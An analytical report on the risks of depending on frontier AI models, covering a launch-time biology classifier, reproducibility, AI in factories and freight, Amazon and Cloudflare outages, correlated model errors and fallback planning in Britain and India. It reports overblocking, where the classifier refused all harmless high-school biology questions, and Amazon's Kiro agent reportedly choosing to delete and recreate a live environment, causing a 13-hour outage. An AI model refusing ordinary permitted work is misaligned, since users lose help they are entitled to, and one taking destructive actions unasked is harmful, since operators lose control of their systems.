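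The biology restrictions were in place before the suspension. seconds0 had informally tested Fable 5, as first launched, on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions. Its classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), while the older Opus 4.8 answered every question. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate means little because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject. The high-school biology result is stronger evidence, because a classifier that blocked only 80% of such questions would block all 15 less than 4% of the time.

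Anthropic answered the complaint about biology on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company said it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone. Its assessments suggested that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and dangerous requests can resemble ordinary research. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

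This is a reasonable case for blocking some advanced work, but a weak one for blocking high-school biology once a better classifier was available. Anthropic said its new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

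The improvement creates a problem for anyone repeating a study. Suppose a team sent Fable 5 1,000 questions about diseases in July, and 300 of them fell back to another model. If the team repeated the study in late August and the 85% reduction applied to these questions, 45 would fall back. Fable 5 would answer 255 questions that another model had answered in July, although the team had changed nothing. The answers might get better, but the team could mistake the change for a scientific finding.

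Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later announced a biology access programme developed with the US government. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. If a laboratory in the programme publishes a result that depended on those looser safeguards, a laboratory outside it may be unable to repeat the result, even though both can buy Anthropic's models.

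### What researchers have to record

Journals have asked for some of the necessary information for several years. Since 2023, *Science* has told authors to report the full prompt, the AI tool and its version. *Nature* asks authors to document any use of a language model in the methods section. It also bars models from being authors because they cannot be accountable for the work. The human authors therefore remain responsible for whatever a model contributed.

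The European Commission, a research funder, issued non-binding guidelines in 2024 that advise researchers to name the tools they used substantially, with details such as the version and date, and to share prompts and outputs where relevant. The mathematics advisory group's recommendations to AI companies are also non-binding and include publishing all prompts and the agents' reasoning, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. OpenAI's ten summaries disclosed much less than this.

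Researchers sometimes can't report exactly which model they used, even if they want to. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a mathematics paper prepared with the help of AI agents, includes a disclosure that OpenAI's Codex drafted. The disclosure names the GPT-6 family but says that the exact model identifier was "not exposed in this session". Authors can meet a journal's requirement for a version number only if the developer reveals it.

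A fuller record would include every prompt and output, the date of each run, any notice that a different model had answered, and the choices people made afterwards. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a way to check and attribute AI-produced results, includes the instruction files and the record of its example run. With such a record, readers could see what the model contributed even after it was retired. In a dispute like the one over the enzymes, they could also see which ideas a research group had supplied before the model answered.

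## Factories and freight: models connected to machines and goods

Factories and freight companies mostly use frontier models for office work, such as drafting code and answering emails. The harm they suffer from losing a model or acting on its mistakes depends on how directly the model is connected to their machines.

### Four levels of involvement

A model can advise staff, write code for machines, plan production or routes, or command equipment directly.

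| What the model does | Example | If the model is lost | If the model makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises staff | A technician asks why a pump is vibrating | The technician reads the manual or asks a colleague | The technician may notice before acting |
| Writes control code | An engineer asks for a program to run a conveyor | Existing machines keep running, but new programs take longer | The error stays in the machine until someone finds it |
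| Plans production or routes | An agent decides which orders go on which truck | Staff plan by hand and a backlog grows | Goods leave late or go to the wrong place |
| Commands equipment | A model sets the temperature of a furnace | Another controller has to take over immediately | The furnace may overheat before anyone can react |

Control code is unusual because a factory that loses its coding assistant for a week can carry on producing. But if the assistant wrote a faulty stop routine last year, the fault will still be there long after the factory has stopped using the model.

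### What companies have deployed

Siemens' assistant for factory engineers drafts programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged computers that run machines and processes. An engineer describes what a machine should do, tests the resulting program and loads it onto the PLC, which then runs it without contacting the assistant. Siemens said in October 2024 that the assistant's users included Schaeffler, which makes bearings and car parts, and thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering, which builds production machinery. If the underlying OpenAI model became unavailable, both companies would lose help with new programs on the same day, but their existing machines would keep working.

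C.H. Robinson, a freight broker that arranges transport between companies shipping goods and the carriers that own the trucks, uses models for planning. By December 2025 its AI agents had performed more than 3 million shipping tasks, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* (2025). C.H. Robinson (2026) says the agents deliver a price quote in 32 seconds and process an order in 90.

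FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere* explains that the quoting agent sends customers prices that a separate pricing engine calculates from current market data. If the agent's language model failed, an employee could presumably still enter the details of a load and get a price from the engine, though more slowly.

C.H. Robinson's orders agent collects the details needed to book a shipment and chooses between a whole truck and a shared one (less-than-truckload). The company's *What Is Lean AI?* says the agent handles 5,500 truckload orders and saves 600 hours of work a day. Replacing it for a day would take about 75 extra people working eight-hour shifts. The company also says that each employee handled over 40% more shipments a day after two years. At their old pace, the same staff could handle only about 71% of today's volume, although some of the gain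 may have come from changes other than AI.

If C.H. Robinson lost its language models, its older software would still process some orders automatically. Before generative AI, the company had automated half its less-than-truckload orders through its online platform and direct connections to customers' systems. The share is now 75%. If the older systems still handle half, staff would have to take over about a quarter of all these orders.

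The freight broker C.H. Robinson says it builds and owns its AI, but a company can own an agent without owning the model it runs on. A customer story published by Microsoft describes the broker's email tools as generative AI based on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Unless that has changed, an outside company can interrupt those tools.

C.H. Robinson analysed truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found 7% better on-time pickups when AI had handled the orders and appointments. The company reports this as an association, so AI may not have caused the improvement. If AI agents mostly received simple orders and staff dealt with the difficult ones, the shipments AI handled would have done better anyway.

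### Why language models stay away from machine controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, usually repeating this cycle many times a second. Its designers know the longest time a cycle can take. Suppose a saw has a light beam 30 cm in front of the blade, and a worker's hand moves through the beam at 2 metres a second. The controller has 150 milliseconds to stop the blade. If it first had to wait two seconds for a language model's output over the internet, the hand could reach the blade well before the output arrived.

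Even a faster model would still be unsuitable for a safety function, because engineers approve these functions by showing that the same inputs always lead to the same action. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Turning off the randomness helps, but the developer may still replace the model with a new version, and nobody can test every possible input.

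The machine also needs a safe state, a condition it enters by itself when it loses power or a control signal. Many gas valves, for example, have a spring that closes them if the power fails. But stopping isn't always safe. A pump that cools a hot reactor has to keep running, so its local controller needs a rule for what to do when instructions stop arriving.

Engineers can let a language model make suggestions without giving up these protections. If a model proposes running a conveyor at 1.5 metres a second and the PLC rejects any speed above 1.2, the conveyor stays within its limit. It can also continue at its last approved speed if the model becomes unavailable. But a speed limit doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as sending a box to the wrong truck.

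### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. Nine security agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber agency. It covers machine learning, language models and agents used with operational technology such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs).

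The agencies distinguish predictive models trained on sensor data, which typically run close to the equipment, from language models, which typically run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant. Some modern controllers run small predictive models to spot anomalies or balance loads. The agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because it is unreliable and may invent plausible but false information.

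The guidance has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to check its outputs and work without it.
- Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and tests away from live equipment.
- Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

In a fictional example of the second principle, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets measurable goals, such as 25% less downtime, and requires false alarms to be rare enough that operators don't grow tired of them. A company that follows this advice can also reject a system that works but doesn't justify the added complexity.

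CISA and its partners treat a model that recommends maintenance differently from one that changes how equipment runs. Staff can put recommendations through the plant's normal approval process. When a model controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it, so their guidance calls for safety thresholds, independent sensor readings and points where a person has to step in. They also prefer systems that send data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the plant. This removes one route for an attacker and limits what a faulty model can do.

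Human oversight works only if people keep their skills. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may forget how to run equipment manually. They suggest training staff to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and what they observe themselves.

The agencies' advice on vendors is especially relevant to the withdrawal of a model. They advise operators to ask where a product's models run, whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection, and when staff can turn off the AI features. They also say vendors should tell customers about any signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The agencies warn that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments, even against a customer's interests. That warning was about data, but the US order against Anthropic six months later showed that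 it also applies to model access.

The guidance on fail-safe design recommends that operators plan how to bypass or replace an AI system and decide in advance when poor performance should trigger a return to ordinary automation or manual control. These plans belong in the plant's existing safety and incident procedures. The advice is sound, but it sets no maximum time for the changeover. A treatment plant that takes an hour to switch to manual control may comply even if its process becomes dangerous in ten minutes.

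The guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing law. According to the guidance, current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so operators have few detailed rules to follow. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 with a starting date of January 2027, is stricter where it applies. It requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It mainly governs placing machinery on the market, so it would have little effect on a planning agent in a freight office.

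### The Amazon interruptions

News reports linked AI tools to interruptions at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 and on its shopping website in March 2026. Neither case involved a factory, but cloud engineers control servers through software much as factory engineers control machines. The cases are useful evidence of how a model's mistake can reach infrastructure, although Amazon disputes the reported cause of both.

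In mid-December, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The agent had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody else had to approve its changes.

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. In a statement published by The Standard, the company said the region was in mainland China. Amazon also said a report of a second cloud interruption was entirely false.

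Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system. But according to the newspaper, the agent chose to delete it, and Amazon did not address that choice in its statement. If both accounts are accurate, either tighter permissions or an agent that asked before deleting anything could have prevented the interruption. Amazon later decided to require a colleague's review for access to live systems, which makes sense whether the problem was the permissions or the agent's choice.

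The March incidents were more disruptive. Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, and one stopped customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months, but the reference was gone by the meeting to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established, and he promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

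Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than it should have. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon originally blamed the checkout failure on a software deployment, but it is unclear whether that was the incident involving the wiki. Amazon also denied reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

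Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* called Amazon's outages a stark reminder that even the biggest organisations can stumble when they deploy AI. The warning is fair, but AI's involvement in an incident doesn't show that it caused the incident. Suppose engineers use AI for 60% of their changes, and these changes fail at the same rate as the others. Among four unrelated failures, the chance that at least one involved AI would still be about 97% (1 − 0.4⁴). To find out whether AI made failures more likely, Amazon would have to compare failure rates for AI-assisted and other changes to similar systems. It has not published such a comparison.

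AI could lead to more failures even if it didn't raise the failure rate. If it let engineers make twice as many changes, each as likely to fail as before, failures would double. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, raised a similar concern with Rogelberg, saying that faster coding can disrupt the way companies check and deploy software.

The two cases are weak evidence about faulty AI-written code, because the December report concerns an agent's action and, by Amazon's account, the March incident began with bad advice to a person. They are better evidence that a company needs to limit the damage any single change can do, whether a person or an AI proposes it. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for Amazon's software engineers that puts the outcome ahead of the choice of tools. That fits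 Amazon's view that its engineers remain responsible for what their tools do.

### A warehouse without its planning model

Suppose a warehouse runs day and night and receives 600 orders an hour. A frontier model reads the orders and plans how workers should collect and load the goods, which lets the warehouse handle up to 750 an hour. One morning the model becomes unavailable for eight hours. The conveyors and scanners still work, but staff planning by hand can manage only 350 orders an hour.

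The backlog grows by 600 − 350 = 250 orders an hour, so 2,000 orders are waiting when the model is restored after eight hours. New orders keep arriving, so the warehouse can clear only 750 − 600 = 150 orders an hour from the backlog. Clearing it all takes 2,000 ÷ 150, or about 13 hours and 20 minutes, so losing the model for eight hours disrupts the warehouse for more than 21.

If the warehouse handles orders in the sequence they arrive, the disruption delays about 12,800 of them, by an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes and at most 3 hours and 20 minutes. Even an order delayed only briefly may have to wait until the next day if it misses the last truck of the evening.

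Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Situation | Orders waiting when the model returns | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,000 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Staff take two hours to start planning by hand, and no orders move until then | 2,700 | 18 hours |
| Staff can plan 450 orders an hour by hand | 1,200 | 8 hours |
| The warehouse can normally handle 850 orders an hour | 2,000 | 8 hours |
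| 720 orders arrive every hour | 2,960 | 98 hours 40 minutes |

The busy season is the worst time to lose the model. When orders rise by 20%, recovery takes more than seven times as long because the warehouse has capacity for only 30 extra orders an hour. A manager who tested the fallback in a quiet month could easily, and wrongly, think the warehouse was safe.

Faster manual planning and higher normal capacity each cut the recovery to eight hours, but the first keeps the backlog smaller throughout. The warehouse could plan that fast by keeping its older optimisation software on its own computers, provided staff still knew how to use it. Staff could also load urgent goods such as medicines first. The backlog would take just as long to clear, but the longest delays would fall on orders that can wait.

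## Replacing a lost model: spare capacity, shared errors and domestic alternatives

The usual advice to a company that depends on one model is to keep a second one ready. This assumes that whatever stops the first model won't also stop the second, and that the second will have capacity for new customers. An outage in November 2025 is a good test of the first assumption.

### The Cloudflare outage

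Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025 many of those sites stopped loading. ChatGPT and X were among the services that went offline, according to Eastern Eye's *Cloudflare fault sweeps through major platforms as services stall* (2025). xAI's chatbot Grok is available on X, so someone who switched from ChatGPT to Grok on X that morning could have met the same error page.

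Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change its engineers made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. A routine query then returned duplicate rows. Cloudflare used the results to build a file for a machine-learning model that judges whether a visitor is a bot, and the duplicates doubled the file's size. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 entries and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed.

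The system made a new file every five minutes. At first only some were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare gives the start as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline, while ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025) dates the first failures to about 11:30. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the start, and the last services recovered at 17:06, more than five and a half hours after it.

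Several fallbacks failed along with Cloudflare's network. Its engineers moved two services to an older version of the traffic software, which had the same flaw, though with milder effects. Most customers who wanted to change their settings couldn't log in. Downdetector, a site for checking whether a service is down, also relied on Cloudflare.

Sites run by customers on the older software stayed up, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people.

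OpenAI's models were presumably still running throughout, but people couldn't reach them. The same may have happened in a larger failure. Newsbomb's *Προβλήματα στην λειτουργία εργαλείων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* described ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Cursor all failing in the same minute, and attributed the failures to shared infrastructure such as Cloudflare. The Greek site inferred the cause from the timing, so its explanation is much weaker evidence than a company's own report.

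Even a small risk shared by two suppliers can cause most of the time that both are unavailable. If two developers are each unreachable 0.5% of the time, independently of each other, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If they also share a network that is down 0.1% of the time, the total rises to about nine hours. A company can avoid some of this shared risk by reaching its second model through a different cloud company and network, but it has to ask both suppliers which cloud companies and networks their services depend on, and these may change.

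### Where the displaced work would go

Now suppose the second developer is reachable. Three developers carry 50, 30 and 20 units of demand, and each could serve 15% more than it does now. If the largest fails, the other two have 4.5 and 3 units of spare capacity. Together they can absorb 7.5 of its 50 units, leaving 42.5 unserved.

| Developer that fails | Units that need a new home | Spare units at the other two | Share absorbed | Headroom needed to absorb everything |
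|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50 | 7.5 | 15% | 100% |
| Middle | 30 | 10.5 | 35% | 43% |
| Smallest | 20 | 12 | 60% | 25% |

If every developer had 15% headroom, the others could fully replace only a developer with 13% of the market or less. The shares in the example roughly match Menlo Ventures' estimates of API spending, although spending is only a rough guide to computing load. Developers rarely publish their headroom.

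A company that tests its fallback alone will not find out whether the second developer has enough capacity for a real failure. If one bank moves its work there on an ordinary day, it adds little load and the test succeeds. In a real failure, the lost model's other customers would move their work at the same time.

Retries make the shortage worse. If software repeats each rejected request twice, the 42.5 unserved units become 127.5 units of traffic at two developers that can serve only 57.5 between them. Cloudflare had this problem on a smaller scale when, after its main fix, a backlog of login attempts and retries began to overwhelm its dashboard. The dashboard was unreliable from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30. A frontier model's answers take far more computing than logins, and a developer may have no idle chips to add.

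The shortage would be less severe if, say, half of all demand could wait until the next day. The two surviving developers could then postpone 25 units of their own customers' work and, with their 7.5 spare units, take on all 25 urgent units from the failed developer. But they would have to put new customers' urgent requests ahead of regular customers' routine ones, and the regular customers' contracts may forbid this.

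Customers could also accept a weaker model. If a smaller model needs a fifth as much computing power for the same work, the 7.5 spare units could serve 37.5 units of displaced work. A hospital or bank that can't risk being turned away could pay to reserve capacity with a second developer. This protects the buyer, but if the developer sets aside existing machines, other customers have less capacity to draw on.

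If a model were withdrawn for a long time, the market would adjust, because the owners of the chips that ran it could rent them to another developer. That might take weeks, so it would not help a payment system that needed a replacement on the first night.

### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements of shared mistakes. It uses three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs.

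When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced matches about 13% and 33% of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. A customer who bought one to back up the other would have had almost no variety despite using two suppliers.

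Models agreed more when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, agreement rose by 13.5 percentage points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 2.2 points when they shared a developer. Buying from a different company therefore gives limited protection if both companies sell very accurate models.

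These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong. A company also needs to know how often both are wrong on the same question, which requires a different number. Suppose each model errs with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if they always occur together. The chance that both err is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

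The *p*² term is the rate at which both models would err if their errors were independent, and the other term is the extra overlap. At *p* = 10% and *ρ* = 0, both models err on 1% of questions, so the second is right on 90% of the questions that the first gets wrong. At *ρ* = 0.5, both err on 5.5%, and the second is right on only 45% of the questions that the first gets wrong. In general, this share is (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*).

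That figure is right for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hold a payment, because two wrong answers always match. If there are several possible wrong answers, two mistaken models may disagree, and the disagreement is a warning. For example, if *ρ* = 0.5 and 60% of joint errors match, as on Helm, 2.2 of the 5.5 joint errors in 100 questions would show up as disagreements. Comparing the answers would then expose 6.7 of the first model's 10 errors. A person would still have to work out which model, if either, was right.

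Several 2026 papers measured *ρ* or something close to it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The last column gives the formula's result, assuming each model is wrong 10% of the time.

| Pair of models | *ρ* | Share of the first model's errors that the second catches | Source |
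|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier judge and an open-weight judge | 0.07 | 84% | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| Frontier judges from different developers | 0.42 | 52% | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| Image models from different families | 0.53 | 42% | *Hidden Clones* |
| Image models from the same family | 0.67 | 30% | *Hidden Clones* |

The frontier judges were right about 89% of the time, so 10% is a fair approximation of their error rate. The open-weight judges made more mistakes, so a company using one as a check would have to investigate more false alarms. The low correlation in the top row is encouraging, but it comes from one test, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* could not identify its cause. On a second set of questions, about safety, Gemini judges were barely more correlated with each other than the open-weight judges were.

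On some tasks, even using models from different families may not help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values was limited, and errors were no more alike within a family than between families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Those models are now old, and both papers measured the size of errors, so their figures can't be used in the formula. The figures still matter to an investor who asks three models for a forecast and is reassured when they agree.

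Adding more models helps less than it seems to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote offered no way to identify which one.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the pairwise correlations predicted. The prediction was still too low when only one model per developer was included. Some of these questions may have had wrong official answers, in which case models that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

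The same overlap can harm people who deal with many firms. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of that difference is legitimate, since good screening methods should often reject the same unsuitable people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other places to try.

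How much this matters depends on why a company wants the second model. If the second model is meant to take over during an outage, similar behaviour is almost an advantage, because the work continues with mostly familiar mistakes. If the company is leaving the first model because of a fault, or using the second as a check, it needs a model that fails differently, so one standby may not serve both purposes.

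### What a switch involves

Suppose an insurer's software uses a model to read medical reports and summarise injury claims. The programmers can switch the software to another developer's model in minutes, but replacing the original model involves much more work than that.

They first have to revise the prompts, because an instruction that stops one model from guessing a missing date may not stop another. If the software also lets the model use tools, for instance to look up a policy or put a payment on hold, a new model that fills in the wrong field could hold the wrong payment. The insurer's contracts and privacy notices may also allow only certain companies to handle the medical reports, or allow them to be handled only in certain countries.

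*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) lists what a regulated firm must do before it can start testing a model internally: supplier and cyber onboarding, a security assessment, due diligence on the provider, data-handling agreements and access controls. The insurer would then run old claims through the new model and compare the results with its staff's decisions. Staff also need practice with the new model, because an experienced claims handler knows which of the old model's summaries to distrust, and that knowledge may not carry over.

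The insurer can do nearly all of this in advance. The paperwork stays valid for a while, but the tests go out of date whenever either model changes. If both developers release a new version every three months, the pair changes eight times a year.

A sensible routine is to send 5% of ordinary claims to the second model every day. This keeps the contract, permissions and prompts in working order, and staff see enough of the model's output to learn how it usually responds. It doesn't show that the second developer could handle the other 95% on a day when everyone else who relied on the lost model is switching too.

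### Ranking possible substitutes

A firm can't run detailed tests on every possible replacement, so it needs a shortlist. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, proposed building one from public benchmark results. The method maps 452 published benchmarks to standard categories of work, such as analysing data, then maps those categories to 38 areas of banking. As of June 2026 it covered 288 models.

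A benchmark gets more weight if it still separates the best models, if many recent models have been tested on it, and if those include the newest ones. Hudson scores each property from 0 to 1 and multiplies the three scores to get the weight. A benchmark that separates models well (0.9) but has few results (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of only 0.054.

Each model is then compared with every other on each benchmark, and the one with the higher score gains rating points, as the winner of a chess game does. Hudson rescales the final ratings to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For each model in use, the fallback is the highest-rated model from a different provider, as long as the drop in rating is small enough to accept. A drop of 2 points is minor, but a drop of 10 is enough to take a model from the top few per cent to about the top sixth.

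This reveals some weaknesses before an emergency. If only one developer's models are good enough for several important tasks, the bank can report that as a concentration risk. But the ratings are based on public scores, many published by the developers themselves, and there are few good tests of regulatory work. The ratings also count a win by 0.1 points the same as a win by 20. Hudson treats the result as a first screen and says any fallback needs its own security, legal and risk review.

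The method also favours the most capable substitute, which, if Kim and colleagues are right, is likely to share more of the original's errors. And if many banks rank models from the same public scores, they will tend to choose the same fallback, which will then need enough capacity for all of them. A bank could correct for shared errors by measuring how often each candidate fails on the same past cases as the original. It can't solve the capacity problem on its own, because it doesn't know what other banks have planned.

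### Britain's estimate

Governments started asking similar questions after the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models. In August the UK Cabinet asked the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade to estimate the damage if Britain lost access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. The estimate was due within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published it.

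The cost to Britain depends heavily on whether it loses all the models or only gets new versions late. Suppose today's models add £5 billion a year to the economy and the next version would add another £500 million. Getting the new version six weeks late would cost about £58 million. Losing all the models for six weeks would cost about £580 million, not counting the disruption to firms that had reorganised their work around them. The reported request was about new versions, the cheaper case, although officials also wanted to know the risk to cybersecurity.

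Britain has no frontier model of its own. It sought an exemption from the June order and was refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too. That protection may not last, because two weeks later the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, so it can now be selective. Martin also warned that Washington could use access as leverage.

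The UK government would prefer to gain leverage by becoming important in parts of the AI supply chain. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that Britain was better placed to do this than to build the whole supply chain at home. He argued that settling for models less capable than those at the frontier would itself compromise security, for instance in defence. This is a strong argument against relying only on domestic models, but building leverage takes years.

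Others want more protection against losing access. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, recommended keeping access to the best foreign systems while exploring a publicly governed British model, according to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*. A paper announced by the University of Surrey proposed adding the loss of frontier AI to national risk registers and negotiating guarantees of access between governments. A guarantee agreed in advance should be more reliable than a request made during a crisis, though governments usually keep the right to make exceptions for national security.

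Britain is also spending £1.1 billion on computing equipment. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, which covered a critical report by a parliamentary committee, objected that computers don't guarantee access to models. But they would let Britain run models it already has a copy of.

### India's reported plan

The Indian government may go further and ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (9 November 2026). An unnamed official said this could include telling critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. Rising Kashmir's opinion article *The Home-Grown Paradox* noted that no ministry has confirmed the plan on record and no order has followed.

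In October S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, took a milder position on the record, calling for a "judicious mix" of domestic and foreign technology, according to The Tribune's *Use of proprietary AI models poses data transfer risks*. His main worry was that Indian data would leave the country and help to train foreign models. A rule favouring domestic models would address both that worry and the risk of a shutdown.

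It is unclear whether the substitutes are good enough. The government has approved 20 models from 12 startups, but several of the companies will need another 12 to 15 months to release theirs. One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. In June another official had put Indian and open-source models at "probably 60-70-80 per cent", according to Rediff's *How India Is Building AI Resilience Amid Global Access Restrictions* (2026). Neither official named a test to support these figures.

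If the 80% means that an Indian model can do 80% of the tasks as well as a frontier model, a department can use it for those and find another way to do the rest. If it means that the Indian model gets 80% of the frontier model's score, the result may be much worse. When a frontier model is right 90% of the time, a model with 80% of that score is right 72% of the time, so it makes 28 mistakes in 100 instead of 10. For an analyst summarising intelligence reports, those extra mistakes could be more dangerous than a rare shutdown.

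India could reduce the danger by requiring critical departments to have a tested domestic fallback while letting them use whichever model works best from day to day. Domestic developers would get less revenue and experience from a standby role than from daily use, which is the best argument for a firmer preference for domestic models. That preference could start with work that Indian models have already proved capable of doing.

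### Open-weight models as a reserve

Both countries could also use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They still trail the best closed models overall, but Hudson found that the gap narrowed substantially between January 2023 and June 2026 in two broad kinds of work, decision-making and computing, and that open-weight models matched or led closed ones in several areas of banking. These findings come from public benchmarks, which are weaker evidence of performance on long, unsupervised tasks. The lag is likely to be small for summarising a document and larger for the specialised cyber work that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict.

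The main advantage of open-weight models is that nobody can switch them off remotely. Once an Indian ministry has a copy on its own machines, an American order to the developer can't delete it, and the developer can't change it overnight with an update. The copy will also still exist in five years, so researchers can use it to repeat a study.

A domestic alternative still needs chips. India's shared pool has more than 38,000 of them, mostly made by the American company Nvidia, according to Rising Kashmir. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* says relying on foreign hardware exposes the country to supply problems and high import costs. But losing access to new chips would cause harm much more slowly than losing a model. If 5% of a ministry's chips failed each year and it could buy no replacements, it would still have about 90% of them after two years. An embargo would mainly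 stop the ministry from adding capacity or running larger models.

Users also depend on the maintainers of the model and its surrounding software, who are often in the United States or China. If the maintainers stop, a user's copy keeps working but gradually becomes outdated, and somebody else has to fix any security flaws. A ministry that replaces an American service with a Chinese open-weight model avoids the risk of a sudden cut-off, but it must check the model for hidden behaviour that its tests may miss. It also has to run its own safeguards and monitoring, which a developer would otherwise provide.

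Keeping backup machines ready for emergencies is expensive. An industry taskforce backed by executives at Microsoft, Cisco and other companies wants the UK to require fallbacks for public services that use hosted frontier models, starting with healthcare, according to ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership*. Suppose one hospital group needed eight chips to run an open-weight model for its urgent work, at a rent of £3 an hour each. Keeping them ready all year would cost about £210,000. Ten groups could share the eight chips for about £21,000 each, which would work well if their usual models failed on different days. If all ten use the same frontier model, they will all need the chips at once when it fails.

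## Who is liable when a widely used model causes harm

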